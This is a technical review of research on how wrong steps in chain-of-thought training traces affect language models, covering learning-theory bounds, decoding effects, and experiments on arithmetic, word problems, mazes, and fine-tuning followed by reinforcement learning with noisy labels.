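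The bagging paper does include one result about wrong traces. Running a whole committee of generators is expensive, so Altabaa and colleagues let the committee write traces for new questions and fit a single generator to them. If the committee's trace is wrong on a share ε̂ of questions, the single generator's trace error is at most

5ε̂ + a term that shrinks as the number of questions grows

The errors may follow any pattern, and each bad trace may contain any number of wrong steps. With 2% bad traces, the upper bound on the error rate approaches 10%. With 20%, it approaches 100% and so guarantees nothing. The factor of 5 comes partly from having finite data. With unlimited questions, the fitted generator would disagree with the committee on at most a fraction ε̂ of them, because the correct generator disagrees with the committee on no more than that. The committee disagrees with the truth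 on another ε̂, so the total error would be at most 2ε̂.

### How much a trace reveals

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, treat noisy data more directly. They start with a measure of what a clean trace adds to a clean answer. Let two hypotheses each map a question to a trace and an answer. The CoT information between them is

I = −ln P(same trace and same answer)

where the probability is over random questions. Suppose that a wrong hypothesis gives a wrong answer to just over 1% of questions, but that its trace differs from the correct one on half of them. Answers alone expose it about once in 100 examples, and traces expose it every second time. For a whole class, I(ε) is the lowest CoT information between the correct hypothesis and any rival with an end-to-end error above ε. Then

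m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

clean examples are enough. With a million hypotheses, δ = 1% and no rival harder to expose than the one above, that's 27 examples. For answers alone the formula has ε in place of I(ε), which gives about 1,840.

I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so in this theory clean traces can't hurt. A related formula for mixed datasets weights each answer with a full trace by I(ε) and each answer without a trace by ε. In the example, one answer with a full trace is worth about 69 without. A developer who deletes a suspect trace and keeps its answer therefore keeps very little of the value a good trace would have had.

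Traces with wrong steps can do harm. In the agnostic case, no hypothesis fits the data perfectly, and the aim is to do almost as well as the best one available. Altabaa and colleagues give an extreme example in which the hypothesis class can reproduce every answer in the data but none of the traces. A learner that ignores the traces succeeds, but one that picks the hypothesis with the fewest wrong traces has no basis for choosing, because every hypothesis gets all of them wrong.

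The agnostic theorem replaces I(ε) with the gap between how often a hypothesis with poor answers gets the trace wrong and how often the best hypothesis does. Its bound on the number of examples needed grows as 1/gap², so random flips look very harmful. With 50-symbol traces and a 10% flip rate, even the correct hypothesis matches only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the training traces. The gap is then at most about 0.5% of its size with clean traces, and the bound grows more than 37,000-fold.

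That figure comes from counting a whole trace as wrong if any symbol in it is wrong. Developers train language models on a loss that adds up over the steps, so a model still learns something from a trace with 45 correct symbols out of 50. The bound therefore overstates the danger for ordinary training. But in their review of related work, Altabaa and colleagues mention a result for models that output probabilities, which applies when no model in the class is right. For a broad family of training objectives, the error of next-token prediction relative to the best available model must grow with the length of the sequence. The independence from length that holds for clean traces may therefore not hold for noisy ones.

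### Traces through a noisy channel

*CoT Information* also has a theorem that puts a floor under the number of examples any learner needs when its labels are noisy. Pick M hypotheses so that any two of them give different answers to at least a share ε of the questions. For some correct hypothesis, the chance that a learner with m noisy examples ends up with an end-to-end error of ε/2 or more is at least

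1 − (m · C · I + ln 2) / ln M

The quantity I is the largest possible average CoT information between two hypotheses drawn from the same distribution. The capacity factor C measures how easily the learner can tell two different traces apart after noise has altered them. Identifying one hypothesis among M takes ln M units of information, and each example supplies at most C · I units. Halving C therefore doubles the minimum number of examples.

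Altabaa and colleagues work out the factor for a simple kind of noise. With probability e, a random draw from all N possible combinations of trace and answer replaces the true one, and

C = (1 − e) · ln(1 + N(1 − e)/e)

A trace of two digits followed by a one-digit answer has N = 1,000.

| Share of examples replaced, e | Capacity factor C | Minimum number of examples, relative to e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
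| 1% | 11.4 | 1 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 24 |

For long traces, the logarithm hardly depends on e. With 50 digits, N is 10⁵⁰, and going from 1% to 50% replacement raises the minimum 2.1 times. This is close to what would happen if the replaced examples were missing, since the intact share drops from 99% to 50%. A random trace of that length almost never resembles one produced by a plausible rule, so a good learner can tell that it's random.

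The table doesn't show that a learner needs few extra examples to cope with noise. Its figures are lower bounds, so the stated number of examples may not be enough. C grows without limit as e goes to zero, so the theorem can't be used to compare noisy data with clean data. The noise is also unusually harmless, because 50 random digits are much easier to recognise as wrong than an annotator's mistake, which usually produces a plausible trace. The quantity e is a share of examples, not a flip rate per step.

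### What a model does with the frequencies it has learned

The theorems so far concern learners that choose among hypotheses. A language model instead outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, and its training loss is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 10% of the labels in some context are wrong, an ideally trained model gives wrong symbols a total probability of 10% in that context. How often it outputs a wrong symbol depends on the method the developer uses to select symbols from these probabilities.

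Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable symbol. Suppose there are V symbols, and that each wrong label is an even draw from the V − 1 wrong ones. The right symbol has probability 1 − η and every wrong one has η/(V − 1), so the right symbol stays on top as long as

η < (V − 1)/V

The limit is 50% for signs, where V is 2, and 90% for digits. When 80% of the digits in the training data are wrong, the right digit has a probability of 20% and each wrong digit has 8.9%, so a model trained on that data could still write every digit correctly. The 90% limit is therefore the right one for judging experiments with randomly corrupted digits, such as those of Havrilla and Iyer.

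Greedy decoding loses this protection if the errors are systematic. Suppose the training traces omit the carry in 60% of the additions that require one. The wrong digit is then the most probable in those additions, so greedy decoding gets all of them wrong, including the 40% that are correct in the training data. The overall flip rate may still look harmless, since additions with a carry could be a small part of the data.

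Errors in the context can also lower the limit, depending on the task. For example, a step might add two earlier digits and keep the last digit of the sum. If the true digits are uniformly random and the errors in both recorded digits are spread evenly, as described above, then the errors in the result are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, and the limit stays at 90%. For the step in the previous section that outputs 1 only if three bits are all 1, nearly every error in the context leads to the same wrong output, 0, and a flip rate of 30% was already too high.

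The third condition is enough data. If a context appears 20 times at a flip rate of 80%, the right digit appears as its label four times on average and each of the nine wrong digits 1.8 times. One of the wrong digits will often match or outnumber the right one. If a context appears only once, there are no other labels to compare, and a model large enough to memorise the label will repeat it whether or not it's right. To do better, the model has to pool evidence from many similar contexts, which in practice means learning the underlying rule.

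### Errors that add up when a model samples

Many applications draw the next symbol at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that has learned the frequencies perfectly then makes errors at the rate η, and the chance that T steps are all clean is

(1 − η)^T

With η = 2% and 30 steps, a sampled chain has a 54.5% chance of containing no wrong steps. Greedy decoding from the same model would make no errors if the conditions above hold.

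Developers often choose a setting in between, sharpening the probabilities before sampling by lowering a parameter called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the 2% is spread evenly over nine wrong digits, this reduces the error rate per step to about 0.005%, and 99.9% of 30-step traces contain no errors. If the whole 2% falls on a single wrong digit, 98.8% of traces contain no errors. Even a moderate change in decoding can therefore hide most of the random label noise a model has learned.

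The formula gives trace error, but how often answers are wrong depends on whether the errors in the training data were local or propagated. An ideal sampling model gives wrong answers as often as its training data do. If the answer is the last of the 30 steps, 2% of training answers are wrong when errors are local, and 45.5% are wrong when errors propagate and never cancel. To match the 2% rate, the model has to continue correctly after its own wrong step by working from the question and the other steps, which a real model may be unable to do.

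*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies generators that draw each bit at random and build on the result, so its setting includes random errors that carry into later steps. A full trace shows only one random draw from each step's probabilities. To learn the probability of the final answer to within an error of ε, measured by KL divergence, it is enough to learn each step's probabilities to within ε/T, where T is the number of steps. For some classes, this requirement can't be loosened much. With a 30-step trace, the error allowed at each step may therefore be only 1/30 of the error allowed in the final answer.

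Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that, for one class of simple generators, learning is computationally feasible from full noisy traces but not from final bits alone, assuming that parity with noisy labels is as hard to learn as most theorists believe. But to succeed in their model, a learner must reproduce the noise along with the rule. When the noise consists of labelling mistakes, a developer wants only the rule. On the 64-bit parity data with propagated errors at 25%, for instance, a learner that matched the final-answer probabilities would do no better than chance.

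The power formula depends on much the same conditions as the 90% limit. It assumes that errors are independent from step to step. If the 2% average error rate comes entirely from a tenth of the problems, where 20% of the steps are wrong, then 90% of traces have no errors, rather than 54.5%. The formula also assumes that an error doesn't change the error rate of later steps, but exposure bias can raise that rate. With too little training data, the model also makes its own mistakes in addition to those it copied.

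### Wrong steps in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, Cui, He and colleagues (2024) find that a transformer is more sensitive to errors in the intermediate steps of these examples than to errors in their final answers. A plausible reason is that an intermediate step is both a target and an input to what follows, whereas the final answer is only a target.

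Step targets in training have the same double role, so the finding gives some reason to expect the same ranking there. But it comes from corrupting the examples in a prompt at test time. A prompt contains only a handful of examples, so a single bad one can be a large share of the evidence. Training averages over thousands or millions, and random errors can cancel, as in Angluin and Laird's theorem. The ranking could even reverse, because a model trained on local errors may learn to ignore an unreliable step, while no later step can correct a wrong answer. We therefore can't infer a tolerable flip rate for training labels from the result of Cui and colleagues.

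## Experiments on synthetic tasks where every step can be checked

To find out how many wrong step labels training can tolerate, researchers need data in which they know every error. Ordinary worked solutions already contain an unknown number of mistakes, and finding them usually takes a human reader. For a synthetic task, a program writes both the problems and the worked solutions. Every solution is correct until researchers corrupt it, so they can set the kind and amount of corruption exactly. A program can also check each step that the trained model writes.

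### Flipped digits in arithmetic

Havrilla and Iyer carried out the first systematic study of this kind. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open pretrained model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 examples of a task and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The main tasks were adding numbers of up to ten digits, doing a mixture of the four arithmetic operations, and finding the median of up to ten numbers. The chain-of-thought traces list the values of a program's variables as they change. For 5 + 6, the trace gives the two digits, their sum of 11, the carry of 1 and the result so far.

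With clean data, writing a trace raised accuracy from 97.2% to 100% on addition, from 60.4% to 95.8% on the mixture, and from 30.6% to 97% on medians. Accuracy on addition was already high without a trace, so addition is a weak test of how bad traces affect answers.

Havrilla and Iyer then flipped digits in the traces and the labelled answers, but not in the questions. The model's accuracy on addition stayed perfect with 70% of the digits flipped in every training example. At that rate, a ten-digit labelled answer is entirely correct about six times in a million, so almost no long sums in the training data had the right answer. With 90% flipped in every example, the model learned nothing.

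Models trained on answers alone were far more fragile. Their accuracy on addition fell steadily to zero as the share of contaminated examples rose to 100%, and the flip rate within those examples made little difference. Accuracy would fall this way if a model repeated the errors about as often as they occur in its training data. GPT-4 showed a similar decline when prompted with six worked additions, some of them corrupted, and no other instruction.

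The collapse at 90% matches the theoretical limit for digit errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. But in a finer sweep with noise in every trace, accuracy on addition held only up to flip rates of about 75% and then dropped quickly. At 80%, the labels still contained enough information, but the model failed to extract it from 20,000 examples. Havrilla and Iyer don't specify how they chose the replacement digits. If they drew from all ten, a "flip" would sometimes restore the original, and the right digit would still be the most common label at 90%. The model would then have failed to extract the available information at 90% too.

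Noise hurt accuracy more on the other tasks. On medians, flipping 25% of the digits did little harm, but at higher rates accuracy fell to about one half once nearly all traces were noisy. The model could still pick out the middle number of a list, but it failed on lists of even length, where it had to average the two middle numbers and the trace does the halving in a single step. In the mixture, most failures came from additions and subtractions that the multiplication and division traces also did in one step. Noise did the least harm where the trace spelled out every small operation.

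### Working around a wrong step

Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model tolerates local errors because it draws on several earlier steps at once, so correct steps can outweigh a wrong one. They didn't look inside the network, but a rough calculation supports a version of this idea. Suppose 70% of the digits in the trace are wrong, and the model adds two digits as the trace records them. Ignoring carries, the label (the digit recorded for the result) would match the last digit of their sum 11.0% of the time and any other given digit 9.9% of the time. That difference would be hard to detect in 20,000 examples. If the model instead takes the two digits from the question, where every digit is correct, the figures are 30% and 7.8%. A model that learned perfect addition from this data probably relied on the question or already knew how to add from pretraining.

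Models don't always have such a fallback. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts that combine in pairs. A real equivalent would be naming a country's capital and then the river that runs through that city. The model writes the intermediate name before the answer. Yao and colleagues swapped internal states between runs and checked whether the output changed, to find which parts of the text each step used. The second step used the intermediate name and ignored the original entity and the first relation, so this model has no other way to reach the answer if that name is wrong.

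Yao and colleagues traced these routes in models trained on clean data, where the intermediate name was always correct. A model trained on noisy traces might learn to go back to the question instead. In a separate experiment, they replaced the correct names in some training traces with random names from the same data. Replacing only the final name had little effect at rates below 20%. Replacing both names did much more harm, even at 5% and 10%. This is consistent with the second step depending on the first, but replacing both names also doubles the number of wrong labels. They also trained the second step on the model's own first step instead of using teacher forcing, so a wrong intermediate label was a target but never an input.

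### Propagated errors and missing lines

Propagated errors did more damage than local ones in the arithmetic experiments. To produce propagated errors, Havrilla and Iyer corrupted each number with a fixed probability when the program created it. Probabilities above 0.5 destroyed performance on every task. On the median task, the model failed to learn how or when to divide by two once the probability passed about 0.3.

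This is the opposite of the ranking in the parity proof, where propagated errors did less harm because they left most relations between steps intact. The parity learner depends on those relations, but Pythia can also work from the question. That helps when errors are local, because the correct value remains the most common label for a given question. When errors propagate, most later labels don't match the values implied by the question, so a model that relies on the question receives contradictory training and would have to rely on the nearest steps instead.

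The form of the traces also matters. A parity trace always has the same steps in the same order, but a corrupted number can make an arithmetic program run longer, and some corrupted traces were much longer than the clean ones. The model must then learn from examples that differ in structure as well as in their digits. A 0.5 probability of propagated errors is also no less corruption than flipping 70% of digits, because it applies to whole numbers.

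Deleting most lines of the training traces hurt accuracy more than deleting all of them. When Havrilla and Iyer deleted each line of every addition trace with a probability of 75%, accuracy fell to 60%. When they deleted every line, accuracy was 91%. They attribute the damage to the many different forms of trace that partial deletion leaves, whereas full deletion leaves a uniform dataset of questions and answers.

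Havrilla and Iyer advise developers to filter out training documents with many propagated errors and to worry less about low or moderate amounts of local noise. The common practice of discarding traces with wrong final answers does roughly this. They also suppose that large models' traces contain mostly local errors, but they didn't test this, and a model that builds each step on the last can easily carry a mistake forward.

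### Grade-school problems, familiar and harder

The arithmetic test problems were in the same range of lengths as the training data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also tests models on problems harder than any they trained on. It uses iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems about quantities that depend on one another. In one five-step problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, a salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and so on. The model has to find the total number of organs in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22.

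The researchers trained transformers with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million problems of up to 15 operations. They damaged the traces in two ways and left the final answers correct. For shuffled traces, they scrambled the first 10% to 100% of the sentences into one unreadable block. For swapped traces, they gave each problem a well-formed trace from an unrelated problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of operations. A model that always answers 0 scores about 15%.

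| Training traces | Up to 15 (training range) | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Shuffling 30% of the sentences in the training traces lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points across the training range and by almost 40 points at 20 operations. A second training run scored 38.1% at 20 operations, compared with 43.5% in the first, so the drop is not an accident of one run. A developer who tested this model only on a typical sample of problems from the training range would conclude that the shuffling had done almost no harm.

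The damage is hard to see in the average over the training range because most of the problems are easy. Nearly half of the test problems in that column need four operations or fewer, and even the model without traces answers all of them correctly. That model's accuracy falls to 94.4% at seven operations, 58.2% at ten and 24.7% at fifteen. The contrast is therefore partly between short and long calculations, and it is already visible at the upper end of the training range.

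This also suggests why light shuffling does so little harm. A network of this size can do about five operations without writing out the steps, and shuffling 30% of a 15-operation trace hides roughly that many. The model can compute the hidden values internally and continue with readable steps. However, later steps may need several of the hidden values, not just the last one, which would help explain why accuracy at 15 operations is 75% rather than close to 100%. The scrambled block may also help, since it still contains the original names and numbers.

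Training on swapped traces gives lower accuracy than training without traces. On problems with ten operations, the model trained on swapped traces gets 36.6% right, compared with 58.2% for the model trained without traces. The steps in a swapped trace are unrelated to the problem, so the model can learn how to solve it only from the answer's term in the loss, and it also has to learn a lot of irrelevant text. Matching the length of the swapped trace to that of the correct one made little difference.

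Small differences in the last column mean little, because two clean runs with the same settings scored 58.0% and 47.3% at 23 operations. A larger difference appeared when a model was trained on traces that were correct but calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. It scored 68.7% at 23 operations, and a second run scored 67.0%, both higher than any clean run. At 15 operations, however, it scored 86.5%, well below the clean model's 98.8%. Perhaps the extra steps gave the model practice with longer calculations. Results on familiar problems can therefore rank two kinds of training data in the opposite order from results on longer problems.

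### Traces from the wrong maze

Experiments on mazes seem to show that the content of a trace hardly matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a search algorithm that first explores the cells with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. Each trace records every cell the algorithm considers, and the final answer is a path to the goal. In a swapped version of the training data, they gave each maze the trace from a different maze but kept its own correct path as the answer.

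They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with the A* traces written in plain English. They trained both models on loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm. Depth-first mazes also have no loops, but their corridors are longer, and Drunkard's Walk produces open caves. The table shows the percentage of valid paths.

| Training data | 380M: Wilson | 380M: depth-first | 380M: caves | 8B: Wilson | 8B: depth-first | 8B: caves |
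|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

In the small model, swapped traces did about as well as correct ones on mazes without loops, and both did far better than no trace. The difference between swapped and correct traces was larger for models trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, where loops can occur. On the caves, 95.4% of these models' paths were valid with swapped traces and 62.1% with correct ones. Swapped traces also did better than correct ones on every type of maze when the team repeated this comparison with new starting weights.

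Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue from these results that a trace may help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the steps mean. They rely mainly on models trained on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy on Wilson mazes was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% at half and 60.0% at three quarters. It then rose, and with all traces swapped it matched or exceeded the accuracy with all traces correct. Havrilla and Iyer's results with missing lines follow the same pattern, since removing most of the lines did more harm than removing them all.

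A round of reinforcement learning also reversed the damage from mixing. The model that had started with three quarters of its traces swapped reached 91.2% on Wilson mazes, compared with only 82.5% for the model that had started with a quarter swapped.

Results for an 8-billion-parameter model give good reasons not to generalise from the small maze models. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, but swapped traces gave the larger model no advantage over having no traces on four of the five maze types. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five, by 23 points on depth-first mazes. For both the small models and the larger one, training on swapped traces produced a far better model than no training at all. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the larger model may have done so well without traces because its pretraining already included maze problems.

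The small models trained on correct traces may also have struggled more with the form of a trace than with its meaning. Across the five maze types, 35.8% of the traces from the model trained on correct Wilson traces contained text that the checker couldn't parse, compared with 10.1% for the model trained on swapped traces. An A* trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the models often kept writing until they hit the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid path. A model that has learned to write a generic trace may reach the answer more often. That would make swapped traces look better, but it wouldn't show that correct steps are useless.

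The iGSM results challenge the maze results more directly, and they come partly from the same research group. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests that the unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas harder word problems need a longer chain of calculations. The answer to a maze is also a sequence of moves, and the model can base each move on the previous ones, while an iGSM answer is a single number. Valmeekam and colleagues did test longer searches, but only with a model trained on correct traces. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on searches of familiar length to 16.2% on the longest. We therefore can't tell whether swapped traces would do worse on longer searches, as they did on harder word problems.

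### Larger models and more plausible errors

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. Havrilla and Iyer expected larger ones to tolerate more noise but left testing this to later work. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a result consistent with that expectation. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, corrupting 5%, 10% or 20% of the reasoning steps in the training data caused no significant loss of accuracy. If errors are independent, a 20% rate puts at least one wrong step in about half of all three-step traces. The evidence on digit corruption in a model with 32 billion parameters comes from ordinary mathematics problems, where checking every step is harder.

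The kind of error used limits these experiments more than the size of the models does. Random digits, scrambled sentences and traces from another problem are easy to tell apart from correct work, and they don't favour any particular wrong method. A person or a model that makes a mistake usually writes something that looks right, and may make the same mistake on every similar problem. A repeated mistake can become the most likely continuation, like the omitted carries in the previous section. The names that Yao and colleagues inserted are closer to plausible errors, because each was a real name in the right position, but they also varied at random.

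The effect of wrong steps also depends on whether the trace marks them as wrong. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) describes small models trained on equal numbers of correct maze paths and paths that cross a wall. Each bad path ends right after the crossing with an abort marker. Adding these paths reduced the share of outputs that crossed a wall from 22.5% to 9.4%, partly because the model aborted some attempts. The bad paths made the model more reliable because the marker showed which move was wrong.

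A program could insert plausible, repeated mistakes into synthetic traces as easily as random ones, and could check their effects just as precisely. Checking is less precise for ordinary written solutions, because the same step can be worded correctly in many ways, and a program that compares it with a reference solution may reject a valid wording or miss a subtle mistake.

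## Language models fine-tuned on traces with inserted errors

Researchers can get some of the precision of a synthetic task with ordinary word problems by inserting errors into solutions that people have already checked. Misra and colleagues made 360 corrupted versions of GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on each version. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 21.99% of the problems at the first attempt.

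### Six mistakes taken from a real model

The inserted errors imitate ones that the model made. Misra and colleagues gave the model a little training, collected 601 of its solutions with wrong answers, and sorted them by hand according to the type of mistake. Six types accounted for 93.5% of these solutions. The team then wrote a program that inserts a mistake of one of these types into a correct solution, recalculates the later equations from the wrong value, and changes the final answer to match.

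In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct solution doubles 6 to get the number of brown-eyed students, then multiplies by 3/2 to get the class size.

| Version | First equation | Second equation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 18 |
| Calculation error | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
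| Hallucination (a number from nowhere) | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Wrong operand | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

Only the calculation error makes an equation false; with the other five error types, the arithmetic is correct but for a different question. The words around the equations don't change, so a hallucinated 8 still appears in a sentence about students with brown eyes.

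These errors propagate, but less severely than in Havrilla and Iyer's experiments, where each number the program created could introduce a new error. Here each contaminated trace has one wrong equation followed by correct work. For example, the version with the hallucinated 8 still trains the model to multiply the number of brown-eyed students by 3/2, which is the right step. So even at 100% contamination, when every trace contains a mistake, many of the steps are still worth imitating.

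### Early errors and wrong answers did the most damage

Misra and colleagues put the error in either the first or the last equation. They tested three combinations of trace and answer: both wrong, a wrong trace with the right answer restored, and a right trace with a wrong answer. Combining these settings with six types of error and ten contamination shares from 10% to 100% gives 360 configurations, plus one with clean data.

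The main measure, pass@2, counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts gives the right answer. Fine-tuning on clean data gave a pass@2 of 43.61%. This fell steadily as the share of contaminated traces rose, to an average of 13.80% when every trace was contaminated. The original model solved more problems with one attempt than these fully contaminated models did with two, so fine-tuning had made the model worse.

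An error in the first equation hurt the fine-tuned model more than an error in the last. If the answer is wrong along with the trace, both positions produce the same number of wrong answers, so the difference must come from the steps. An early error changes every value that depends on it, while a late one leaves the earlier steps correct. The program that inserted the errors may have added to the damage, because it replaces the old result wherever that number appears later in the solution. If it changes a count of 12 students, for example, it could also change an unrelated 12 further down.

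Fine-tuning did the most harm when a correct trace ended in a wrong answer and the least when a wrong trace ended in the correct answer. By contrast, Cui and colleagues found that errors in the steps mattered more than errors in the answers when worked examples were given in a prompt.

The scoring explains much of the difference. The evaluation program checks only the number after the answer mark. If every training example ends a correct solution with a wrong answer, a model that learns the pattern perfectly will solve each problem, write the wrong number, and score zero. The worst of the 360 configurations came close, with an accuracy of about 0.04%, 43.57 points below the clean configuration. Such a low score doesn't show that the model can no longer solve the problems, because its last equation might still contain the right answer.

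In the opposite case, the model writes a wrong trace but still gives the right answer. This is easiest when the mistake is in the last equation, because the earlier results are all correct and the model only has to do one calculation without writing it down.

The type of error mattered less. All six types lowered accuracy, but hallucinated numbers did so more slowly than the rest. They may have been the mildest error because they vary widely and leave the arithmetic correct. The program draws each hallucinated number at random, usually from 1 to 1,000, so no particular wrong value becomes common, whereas a wrong operator always turns multiplication into division and addition into subtraction. Calculation errors also vary, but they make the arithmetic wrong.

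### Reinforcement learning with correct answers

Misra and colleagues then trained each of the 361 models further with reinforcement learning. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to the same question, eight in this case. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of a solution is

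A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If two of the eight solutions are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. No one has to label the steps, because the model writes them itself.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage, removed almost all the damage. The model first fine-tuned on clean traces reached 60.71% accuracy. At every contamination share, the corrupted configurations averaged within 0.5 percentage points of that, and the worst single configuration was 1.83 points below it. A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with its accuracy afterwards.

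Fine-tuning on the traces still helped, since reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.00%. To find out what the traces contributed, Misra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on tiny sets of three-line examples that each add two random numbers. In some sets, the sums were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on eight wrong sums reached 69.30%, well above the model trained on thousands of correct solutions.

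Misra and colleagues explain this by saying that the model first learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning, including where the reasoning goes, when it ends, and how to mark the answer. It then learns the reasoning that gets the answer right from reinforcement learning. Corrupted traces preserve the form, so they are almost as good a starting point as clean ones. Detailed solutions may be a worse starting point than simple sums, because long training on one style of reasoning makes the model less likely to try others.

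The wrong sums are the best evidence for this account, since they contain no reasoning about word problems. But dataset size confounds the comparison between form and content, because the sets of sums were far smaller than GSM8K and so changed the model less. The model also scored only 60.93% after training on eight correct sums, more than 8 points lower than after training on eight wrong ones. Wrong arithmetic is unlikely to be better training data, so results from such small sets probably vary a good deal for other reasons.

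*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) supports part of the account with a larger model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. It reports that a high score after fine-tuning can reflect simple or repetitive data and doesn't reliably predict the score after reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the model trained on more varied data scored 5% lower than the one trained on repeated data after fine-tuning, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning.

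Still, the full recovery comes from one small model on one dataset of fairly easy problems. GRPO can learn from a question only if some of the model's solutions are right and others wrong. OLMo-2-1B could already solve more than a fifth of the problems, and after reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, at least one of its 32 attempts was correct on 80.1% of them. On problems that a model never solves, there would be no correct attempt to reward. The evaluation also checked only final answers, so we don't know whether the recovered models' steps were as valid as those of the model with a clean start.

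### When the rewards are wrong too

Misra and colleagues took the answers for the second stage from the original GSM8K. A developer whose traces contain mistakes may not have a clean answer key, and reinforcement learning with a wrong key can teach errors instead of removing them.

Suppose the key for the problem about the class says 24 instead of 18. If none of the model's eight solutions ends in 24, they all get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If two do, they each get an advantage of +1.73, and a solution that ends in 18 gets −0.58. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of label. The table shows average accuracy on six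 mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

| Wrong labels | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 44.5 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 36.2 |
| Active | 38.2 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, the model had only 80 usable problems and still gained more than 11 points, whereas 90% active labels left it worse than it started. At lower rates, 10% active labels were about as harmful as 30% inactive ones.

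The model's own answers can also be used to partly correct active labels. Early in training, the model's most common answer to a mislabelled problem was correct more and more often, because the model was also learning from correctly labelled problems. Yang and colleagues replaced suspect labels with the model's most common answer when that answer was stable and becoming more frequent. With half of the labels wrong and active, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%.

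Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a model trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained on clean labels. Some earlier studies had suggested that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang checked the data behind one such result and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these answers before training their own model on the wrong labels. That model did no better than one rewarded for any answer in the required format, so the wrong labels had taught only what Misra and colleagues call form.

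The damage in this experiment grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong labels were mistakes the same model had made earlier, and many were therefore active. The model received 149% more reward on them than on correct labels because they rewarded what it already tended to write. Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found that 62% of 600 examples in which people had translated questions into database queries needed correcting. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

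Training on random whole numbers as labels lowered accuracy below its starting point, which is surprising if most of them are inactive. A likely reason is that dividing by the standard deviation makes rare chance matches produce large updates. A single match in a group of 16 solutions gets an advantage of +3.9, and there were no correct labels to counteract these updates.

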